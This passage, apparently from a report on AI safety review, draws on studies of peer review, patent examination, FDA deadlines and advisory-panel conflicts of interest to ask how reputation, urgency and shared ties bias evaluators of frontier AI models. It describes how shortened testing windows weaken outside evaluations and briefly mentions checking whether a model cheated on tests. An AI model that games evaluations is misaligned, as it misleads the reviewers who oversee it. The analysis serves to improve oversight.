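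Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examiners' task explains this result. Grant reviewers reward ambition, whereas patent examiners compare each claim with earlier inventions, and calling an invention revolutionary does not help with that comparison. This is plausible, and the task may matter more than the profession, but the data are observational, and the result may instead arise because applicants with weak claims write differently. Experienced examiners were more tolerant of promotional language than novices were, perhaps because they had learned to ignore it or because they had become easier to impress.

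### A famous name and a good reputation

An author's name had the largest effect on expert reviewers. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, varied which author's name the reviewers saw. The best comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received a manuscript with one name or none. Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript named Inoua, 48% when it named no one, and 23% when it named Smith. Acceptance or minor changes were recommended by 10% of those who saw Inoua's name and 59% of those who saw Smith's.

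These reviewers had the whole paper and wrote full reports. Those who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on each of six questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. More experienced reviewers, as measured by citations to their work, were no less affected.

Huber and colleagues think the most likely cause is the halo effect, the tendency to let a good impression of a person or organization raise one's rating of unrelated qualities. Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, and psychologists have since found it in ratings of employees, students and teachers. Flattery is a less likely cause because Smith would never learn who wrote which report.

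The experiment tested the effect of a single famous author's name on reviews of a single paper. Nearly half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the paper, so it was a borderline case, and the name would probably have mattered less for an obviously excellent or hopeless paper. Observational evidence from computer science also suggests that names influence reviewers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that, across 71 conferences, newcomers to a conference had fewer papers accepted, relative to other authors, where reviewers could see authors' names.

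A company's good works might have a similar effect on the people who punish it. American law forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and prosecutors negotiate settlements in nearly all cases. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies with higher social-responsibility ratings paid about $2 million less in fines. The ratings did not correlate with the features of the bribes or with the companies' cooperation, and Hong and Liskovich concluded that a halo effect probably influenced the prosecutors.

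*Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019), a revision of the same paper four years later, covers 131 cases and drops the halo effect from the title. Its main explanation is now bargaining. Both sides may expect a jury to go easy on an admired company, so the company can hold out for a lower penalty even if the prosecutor is unimpressed. Hong and colleagues still allow that prosecutors may give such companies the benefit of the doubt.

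The revision reports that a company one point higher on a standardized rating paid 30% less in penalties, or 65% less by a method meant to remove hidden differences between companies. Both percentages are too high because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage. A coefficient of −0.65 corresponds to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%, and the 30% becomes 26%. The 48% also depends on assuming that the amount of law in a company's home state affects its penalty only through its rating. Hong and colleagues also had to estimate bribe revenue for 48 of the 131 cases. The link between reputation and smaller penalties may be real, but it is weak evidence that any expert misjudged the facts of a case.

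### Whether the words and names signal real quality

Perhaps the reviewers were right to be swayed. If better projects are described with stronger adjectives, and better researchers win more prizes, then both are evidence of a project's quality.

Peng and colleagues argue that promotional words in grant applications can signal innovativeness. Applications with more of these words scored higher on a measure of innovativeness based on how unusual their combinations of references were. Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, and the median score was 8. But the score did not predict which applications were funded. If reviewers did not reward innovativeness, at least as measured here, they can't have been rewarding promotional words as a sign of it. Journal reviewers seem similar. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at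 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations.

Promotional language could still signal some other merit. Funded projects with more promotional applications later produced papers in more prestigious journals. But journal editors and readers may also like such language. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* found that, across more than 130,000 abstracts, promotional language predicted more citations. Because the language itself may attract citations, they are a poor test of whether it tracks quality.

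Zhao and colleagues report that promotional language in patents "objectively reflects" novelty, but the link is tiny. One more promotional word per hundred went with a rise in novelty of 0.37 places on a scale of 100, so an examiner who ignored the words would lose very little information about novelty.

An author's Nobel prize is better evidence of a paper's quality than the paper's own claims to be novel or important, and an editor with no time to read might sensibly rely on it. Huber and colleagues' reviewers did have time to read, and they were all given the same paper. A few might have trusted Smith on points they could not check, such as whether he had handled the data honestly, but that is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap in rejections.

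### What carries over to a reviewer with weeks of technical evidence

In principle, more evidence should make a reputation matter less. Let N be the verdict a reviewer would expect from the developer's reputation alone, and T the verdict from the reviewer's own reading of the evidence. A sensible overall estimate is

w × N + (1 − w) × T

where w is the weight on reputation. If the errors in N and T are independent, with typical sizes s_N and s_T, the best weight is w = s_T² / (s_N² + s_T²). With equal errors w is 0.5, so a reputation that makes N ten points more favourable moves the estimate by five points. If weeks of testing halve s_T, w falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves by two.

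This calculation assumes that reputation does not affect T. But reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study gave higher ratings even on whether the data supported the conclusions, so the name may have changed how they read the paper. They may also have reached a verdict first and chosen ratings to match it. If reputation raises T by four points because the reviewer gives the developer the benefit of the doubt on unclear results, and w is 0.2, the total shift is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points, slightly more than in the hasty review. Extra weeks help only if the reviewer spends them on evidence that can contradict the developer.

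An evaluator who runs tests has more of that evidence than someone who reads a finance paper. A model either completes a task or fails, although people still have to decide whether it cheated and whether the task was hard enough. Reviewers of a risk report are more like Huber and colleagues' reviewers, because they judge an argument that someone else wrote and often cannot repeat the work.

Shinohara and colleagues' result is some evidence that a developer's adjectives do little harm when the main result is plain to see. It probably applies less well to a long risk report, where the decisive test may be one of dozens and the developer chooses which to put first. Reviewers with full access to the data can reach a different verdict from the published one. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, describes three trials of antidepressants for anxiety that FDA reviewers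 judged questionable or negative but journal articles presented with spin. The FDA reviewers did not rely on those articles, however, so their verdicts don't show that they would have resisted the spin.

The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI safety review. A 42-point gap for one borderline finance paper cannot be used to estimate how often a safety reviewer would pass a dangerous model. Most of these readers also judged benefit or merit, which in an AI review would bear mainly on V, the value of releasing now. None of them estimated p, the probability of serious harm. Promotional words usually describe the work under review, whereas a mission narrative explains why the developer does the work. The bribery research comes closest to studying such a narrative, but of these studies it leaves the most doubt about whose judgment a good reputation changed.

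Finally, each experiment briefly exposed people to a claim about work they had no part in. AI reviewers may hear a developer's account for years and may have entered the field because they already believed it. Random assignment spreads such beliefs evenly between the groups, which keeps them from distorting the comparison but also prevents these experiments from measuring their effects.

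## How urgency and deadlines change reviews

Like a claim that a product is new or important, a claim that time is short can change what a reviewer thinks of the product, but it can also change how much work the reviewer gets to do. It makes delay look worse, which raises V, the value of releasing now. It also leaves less time to find problems, so reviewers may approve more products without lowering their standards.

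### Why a short review can favour approval

Suppose that 40 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and that each week of testing exposes half of the remaining faulty systems. The reviewer must approve any system with no known fault. With two weeks per system, the reviewer catches 30 faulty systems and approves the other 70, of which 10 are faulty. With one week, the reviewer catches 20 and approves 80, of which 20 are faulty. Halving the testing time raises the share of approved systems that are faulty from 14% to 25%, although the reviewer still rejects every system with a known fault.

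The effect reverses if the developer has to prove that a system is sound. Suppose the reviewer approves only systems that pass a full check, and each week can confirm half of the sound systems still waiting. The reviewer then approves 45 systems in two weeks and 30 in one, so a shorter review keeps more sound systems off the market.

Whether a deadline favors caution or release depends on what happens if the review is unfinished when time runs out. METR put the burden of proof on the developer when it faulted Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. But developers seldom have to wait for an outside evaluator before releasing a system, so an unfinished test can have the same effect as one that found no problems.

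### Patent examiners with fewer hours

American patent law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot set out reasons for rejecting it must grant it. With each promotion, the patent office gives examiners 10 to 15% less time per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* to compare each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not have received better ones.

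| Pay grade | Hours for an application in artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | The same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

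The grant rates cover all fields, including simpler ones where examiners get less than half as many hours. Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because examiners have to combine several earlier documents. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since their inventors had less success with the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application.

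The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign off more of their own work, so weaker supervision may explain part of the rise in grant rates there. But grant rates also rose at the earlier steps, which did not change supervision. Frakes and Wasserman could follow a much smaller group of examiners from grade 7 to grade 14. In that group, the rises at grades 9 and 11 were too small to distinguish from chance, but the total rise was still about 10 points.

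According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, later work by the same pair found that hurried examiners were more likely to allow an invalid patent than to reject a valid one. The toy example predicts the same direction of error when the burden is on the reviewer. Of the evidence on deadlines, these studies come closest to showing that lack of time itself changes expert verdicts.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

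Drug regulators have reasons to approve drugs even when hurried, although a hurried reviewer might be expected to approve fewer because companies must show that their drugs are safe and effective. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It now aims to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Missing the targets could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

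Review deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, approvals in the tenth month jumped.

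It is harder to establish whether deadlines made the drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals from the market and "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News reported the corrected figures in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs compared with 11, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the result.

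The 2011 paper extended this analysis and controlled for each drug's disease, its novelty and its maker's experience. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded that the paper contained clear errors and omitted obvious explanations. After cleaning the data and controlling for more factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in defending its record, but anyone can check the data behind their objections.

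Both sides had few serious problems to analyze and no random assignment. Drugs whose reviews last until the deadline may also be the difficult cases, for reasons the available data do not capture. Because Carpenter and colleagues studied only approved drugs, their results do not show whether deadlines increased the share of drugs the FDA approved.

Haste could plausibly make a drug review harmful without changing the verdict. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they did not have enough time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried that the agency was rushing to finish drug labels at the end of the process. The label tells doctors what dose to use and which patients should avoid the drug, so a reviewer could rightly approve a drug but leave a dangerous omission on its label. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel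 of outside experts, though the evidence is weaker for the last two months before a deadline.

### Approvals before December and the holidays

Reviewers may hurry even when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. No formal target explains this pattern. The FDA, for instance, reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

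Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, and even more in years when December's share of approvals was unusually high. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to arrive in a busy month. The number of reports depends heavily on how many people take a drug, but the American result held when they adjusted for market size.

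The holiday results are less convincing. By the paper's main estimate, American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 140% more adverse-event reports, an increase that seems too large to be explained by a few days of haste. Lunar New Year should make no difference in the United States, and Cohen and colleagues detected no effect on total reports. But an appendix shows roughly two-thirds more reported deaths for American drugs approved in the week before it. Desk-clearing cannot easily explain that, so some of the other differences may also have causes that the analysis missed.

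Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed regulators would approve drugs rather than reject them because an approval immediately counts as output, while a rejection draws protests from companies and patients. Harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. An AI company choosing between a launch and another month of tests faces a similar imbalance, because everyone notices a late product but not an accident that the delay prevented.

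### What delay costs

Slow reviews can also cause deaths. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, strict standards can deprive patients of useful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News, reports that the average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got new drugs more than a year sooner as a result, though some of the improvement came from the extra staff that the fees paid for. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

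Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They assume 77 December drugs a year and about 1,200 reports of adverse effects for a typical drug. A 20% increase in those reports would add about 18,500, of which 7.6% would be deaths. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000 deaths. In all these estimates, they count every reported death as caused by the drug, though a report records only a suspicion that it was.

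None of these studies has a comparable estimate of the lives lost to delay, but the figure of 1,400 deaths, or about 18 per drug, gives a rough threshold. If a more careful review would prevent those 18 deaths but take an extra month, it would save lives overall only if the drug would have saved fewer than 18 people in that month. For a major new treatment, the delay could easily cause more deaths than the review prevents.

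Even so, the value of speed is a poor defence of the December surge. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, they should relax the standard all year, not only for drugs under review before a holiday. Similarly, if delaying an AI release by a month would do real harm, the developer can argue openly for a lower standard of evidence, and that argument should not depend on the date of the launch event.

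### How much time AI evaluators get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

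OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up the work. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (quoted in Goldbach, 2025). The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI told the newspaper that these were nearly identical to the finished models, according to The Decoder.

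Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist, but it is less convincing for expert red-teaming, which can take the AI Security Institute several weeks. GPT-4 is also the only earlier model in the comparison, and its six months may have been unusually long. The report is good evidence that testers had less time and that some objected, but it does not show that OpenAI missed a danger as a result.

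Outside evaluators of other companies' models have also had little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still described the turnaround times that developers demand as "razor-thin". They expect that time limits could also weaken embedded evaluators' work.

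Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but they rarely have time to design new ones or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Allowing more time also has drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the work, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot offer more time could partly compensate by giving evaluators more information or deeper access to the model.

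Too little time makes evaluation results less reliable in both directions. Evaluators in a hurry may understate what a model can do, but they may also overstate it because they cannot repeat a surprising test or check whether the model cheated. METR found such an overstatement in its estimate for GPT-5.4 only because people checked the results. Time pressure favours release mainly when the developer treats a lack of concerning results as evidence that the model is safe.

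Charnock and colleagues based their argument on published practice and expert opinion, and did not measure how many faults a longer evaluation finds. A developer could measure this fairly cheaply by giving the same evaluators another month after release and counting the faults they had missed in the first week.

### Launch dates and arguments for speed

A launch date limits the tests that a reviewer can run, but it doesn't change how much risk is acceptable. A reviewer who is told that rivals are close, or that people will die waiting for AI's benefits, may accept more risk even if the timetable stays the same. More time lets the reviewer run the remaining tests, but it does little to address an argument for speed, which someone has to judge on its merits.

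A deadline and an argument for speed should also affect a review differently. In the toy example, a system that passed one week of tests had a 25% chance of a fault, and one that passed two weeks had a 14% chance. A reviewer who has only one week before launch can report the 25% figure and list the unfinished tests. A reviewer who has accepted an argument for speed may instead complete every test and leave the risk estimate unchanged, but give a more lenient verdict. The patent and drug studies are evidence about time and timetables, but none of them tested the effect of giving reviewers a reason to hurry while keeping their hours the same, so they do not show how persuasive such reasons are.

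Arguments for speed often become deadlines. Congress put the FDA on a timetable after drug companies and patient groups had complained for years that the agency was too slow. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who later said "We have arrived in hell", because the campaign for speed had helped bring toxic drugs to market without rigorous evidence that they worked. City AM links OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and xAI. A developer's belief in the story about rivals may leave an evaluator only a week to test the model, even if the evaluator rejects that story or has never heard it.

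## Financial ties and votes on drug advisory panels

The reviewers in the experiments on wording and famous names had little to gain from any particular verdict. Many real reviewers, however, have worked for the company whose product they judge or for one of its rivals. Such a tie could bias them even when they have enough time and hear no grand claims. Financial ties are the easiest to count, and the FDA's advisory committees provide an unusually good record of them because members disclose their finances and then vote in public.

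Studies of drug advisory panels examine financial ties rather than shared beliefs, so they do not measure the effect of a mission narrative. They are useful because they show how hard it is to detect bias in expert votes even when the tie has a recorded dollar value, which shared beliefs lack.

### How a committee reaches its vote

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each for a field such as cancer drugs or opioids, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, mostly specialists in subjects such as pain treatment, drug safety and statistics, and one of the 11 represents consumers. Core members serve for up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members who know about the drug under discussion. Chaudhry,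 Zhang and colleagues found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024) that temporary members held half of the votes at 88 meetings, and that the median panel had 15 members.

At a meeting, the sponsor (the company seeking approval) presents its evidence through a team of employees and paid consultants. FDA staff take part, and the agency may invite outside scientists to speak. Patients and other members of the public can then speak. After a discussion, the panel members usually vote yes or no on a question from the FDA, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

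The FDA doesn't have to follow a panel's vote, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. Panels voted for approval at 149 of the 219 meetings about new drugs. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs that panels supported and 33% of those they opposed. One year after the vote, it had approved only 12% of the opposed drugs, so many of the approvals against advice came later, when new evidence may have been available.

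This agreement does not prove that the panels have much influence. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may persuade the agency, but they may also predict its decision, or the agency may choose a panel likely to agree with it. The FDA has also been asking for advice less often, holding 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

### Comparing the main studies

A financial conflict of interest is a tie, such as shares, fees or grants, that could bias a reviewer's judgment. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) compared the votes of drug committee members with and without such ties. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get fuller disclosure. The FDA then hired the consulting firm Eastern Research Group to extend the analysis in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA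 Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009).

Later studies used more votes or more information about members. Pham-Kanter (2014) assembled 15 years of votes, and *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) also took account of members' expertise. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies.

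| Study | Years | Sample | Ties compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 2001–2004 | 221 drug meetings, 76 with a usable vote | To the sponsor, to a competitor, or to either | Members with competitor ties voted for the drug more often; too few sponsor ties to tell |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 2001–early 2008 | 310 meetings on drugs, medical devices and biological products | The same | No evidence that members favour their own financial interests |
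| Pham-Kanter | 1997–2011 | 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings | To the sponsor alone, or to the sponsor and its competitors | Members tied only to the sponsor favoured it; no clear effect for the others |
| Cooper and Golec | Before and after a 2007 law | Votes on drug approval | The FDA's narrow definition, and a broader one | Weakly more favourable on the narrow definition, less favourable on the broad one |
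| Gentilini and colleagues | 1997–2022 | 18 published studies | Varied | Mixed |

Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, while the FDA excluded members only 1% of the time. Panels with a larger share of conflicted members were no more favourable to the drug, but that comparison is weak because some panels may have had better drugs to consider. A second analysis compared members at the same meeting, who had heard the same evidence. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17).

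This result came from members with ties to competitors, who were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug. For ties to the sponsor, the ratio was 0.74, but it was based on only 11 meetings and its interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so sponsor ties could have had a large effect in either direction.

It seems odd that panel members with ties to a rival company would help the sponsor. The FDA found this result reassuring, since a member who votes for a competitor's product is voting against their own financial interest. Ackerley and colleagues used the FDA's definition of bias, under which a vote is suspect only if it helps a company the member has ties to, and found no evidence of it.

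Lurie and colleagues had suggested another explanation, which cannot be tested using the FDA's definition. A tie to any drug company may indicate a favourable attitude to the whole industry, which would lead a member to vote for a rival's drug too. Of the ideas in these studies, this one is closest to the worry about mission narratives, because the bias would come from a shared outlook and would benefit companies that had paid the member nothing. Even if this explanation is right, the votes do not show whether working for industry made people favourable to it or whether favourable people were more willing to do the work.

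Lurie and colleagues overstated two of their results. They wrote that a ratio of 1.10 meant the meeting was 10% more likely to favour the drug for each conflicted member, but the ratio describes how an individual member votes. They also reported that removing conflicted members would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only 8. But most panels supported the drug, and removing almost any group of members from such a panel shrinks the margin. If three people leave a panel that voted 12–0, the margin falls from 12 to 9 whether or not they were biased.

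### Ties to one company and ties to many

Pham-Kanter's main contribution was to separate members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members with no ties, the first group had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the sponsor (p = 0.03). Members with ties to both had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.48). Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005).

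Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds of voting for it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.49 gives 2.24, which corresponds to 69%, a rise of nine percentage points. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that the same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, gave a close figure of ten points at a conference. For members of the sponsor's advisory boards, the same calculation gives 88%.

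Votes also varied with the type of financial tie. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) reports that members who owned a stake in the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

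One plausible explanation is that an expert who works for several companies depends less on any one of them and can compare their evidence, while an adviser to a single company hears mainly that company's account of its drug. But companies also choose their advisers, and they have reason to invite people who already think well of their products. In that case, serving on the advisory board would reflect a member's opinion rather than cause it. Whoever selects the panel might exclude the member under either explanation, but the tie itself would be harmless only under the second.

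The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 1.75 for members with ties to both sides. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor, so the bias could be as large in both groups. The interval for the advisory boards runs from about 1.6 to 15, so a substantial bias there is likely, but the estimate of five is too imprecise to rely on.

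Smaller studies cannot settle whether financial ties are associated with votes. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, found no significant association at 34 meetings of one committee, but only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with a tie to the sponsor. Their odds ratio was 1.18, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.39, which is consistent with both Pham-Kanter's estimate and no effect.

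A study that finds no significant link may just have too few conflicted voters, so the "mixed" verdict of Gentilini and colleagues is not evidence that ties are harmless. Lurie, Ackerley and Pham-Kanter all included drug meetings from 2001 to 2004, so their results are not independent. Pham-Kanter's is the largest study with a known number of votes, and it suggests a modest bias among members tied only to the sponsor.

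### How biased members can leave every result unchanged

Lurie and colleagues found that removing the conflicted members would not have reversed the result of any meeting in their sample. That finding is compatible with a large bias. Suppose five panels each have nine members without ties to the sponsor and three with ties, and they vote as follows.

| Drug | Members without ties (yes–no) | Members with ties | Full panel | Result with or without the tied members |
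|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9–0 | 3–0 | 12–0 | Approve |
| B | 7–2 | 3–0 | 10–2 | Approve |
| C | 6–3 | 3–0 | 9–3 | Approve |
| D | 2–7 | 2–1 | 4–8 | Reject |
| E | 1–8 | 1–2 | 2–10 | Reject |

Members with financial ties cast 12 of their 15 votes for approval, or 80%. The others cast 25 of 45, or 56%. The 24-point gap is more than twice the one implied by Pham-Kanter's estimate. Yet removing the tied members changes none of the five outcomes, because the remaining nine are never closely divided. If those nine voted 4–5 against a sixth drug and the three tied members all voted yes, the panel would approve it 7–5, whereas without the tied members it would reject it.

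A 2005 panel meeting on three painkillers, which was not part of Lurie's sample, showed a similar pattern. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Financial ties should rarely change a panel's decision when few members have them. On the committee Khan and colleagues studied, an average of about one vote per meeting came from someone tied to the sponsor. If the tie raised that member's chance of voting yes by nine percentage points, it would add one yes vote about every 11 meetings, and that vote would matter only if the panel were otherwise evenly split. A bias this small is unlikely to explain most approvals, but it could decide close cases, where an agency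 most needs outside advice.

### Expertise and independence

Companies and regulators often want the same experts. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study for the FDA, scored the expertise of 124 standing members using their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a financial conflict, averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31. The size of the conflict, typically about $14,500, had no relation to expertise.

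They then looked for people to replace 17 of the members with waivers and found 70 whose scores were at least as high as the average for members with waivers. Many of these candidates seemed likely to need waivers too, and nobody asked whether they would serve. The report called the prospect of conflict-free panels "speculative" and warned that recruiting such panels could delay decisions. Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied already kept the share of conflicted attendees to 20% or less.

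Publications and citations measure prominence, which may be why companies hire these people, but they do not show that these people judge drugs better. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used the votes to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. Members with industry ties were more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug. Removing the ties had only a small effect on the probability of a favourable vote. These estimates depend on the voting model's assumptions, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

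Cooper and Golec also found that financial ties explained little about how members voted, and that characteristics such as expertise were more strongly related to votes. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. One possible explanation is that the broader definition includes more people with ties to several companies, who showed no clear bias towards the sponsor in Pham-Kanter's results.

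An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also lists associations with advocacy groups among the characteristics that pushed members to vote for or against approval. This is the closest the voting studies come to measuring commitment to a cause. The finding suggests that screening only for financial ties would miss an important influence, though a link with an advocacy group may reflect knowledge of a disease as well as loyalty to its patients.

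In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to committee members with financial ties, which provided a rough test of what happens when regulators exclude such people. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply, while votes for approval increased. If financial ties had been the main reason for approvals, those votes should have fallen. Perhaps less expert members notice fewer faults in a sponsor's case. But the FDA also changed the order of voting in 2007, and the drugs that reached the committees may have changed too, so the rise in approval votes is harder to attribute to the law than the fall in expertise.

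Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes Cooper and Golec's earlier argument that members with financial conflicts did no harm, since panels that included them agreed more often with the FDA's final decisions. Agreement with the FDA is a poor test of a panel's accuracy when the FDA usually follows its panels. A better test would be whether drugs approved on the advice of conflicted panels later had more safety problems.

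A panel can average out its members' separate mistakes, but not a bias they share. A few experts with ties to different companies may therefore do little harm, and their knowledge may justify including them. The same number of experts who had all advised the sponsor would be a much worse choice, because they could share a bias in its favor.

### The present rules

Federal law bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting, members list relevant investments, contracts and grants on a form. If FDA staff find a conflict, the agency can recuse the member, or grant a waiver if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict or the sum is too small to matter. The agency must publish the details of a waiver and the reasons for it at least 15 days before the meeting. Congress removed the cap on waivers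 in 2012.

The rules treat some non-financial ties separately. The FDA calls a member's close relationship with someone involved in the case an "appearance issue". It can authorize the member to take part when the government's interest in having them outweighs a reasonable observer's doubts. The agency granted 123 of these authorizations from 2018 to 2024. The public does not see them because, according to FDA officials, ethics regulations generally forbid their release.

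GAO examined how the rules worked at 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, and the process led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, less than 5% of that person's non-property investments. Other drug committees had broadly similar results, though the cancer committee received 24 waivers.

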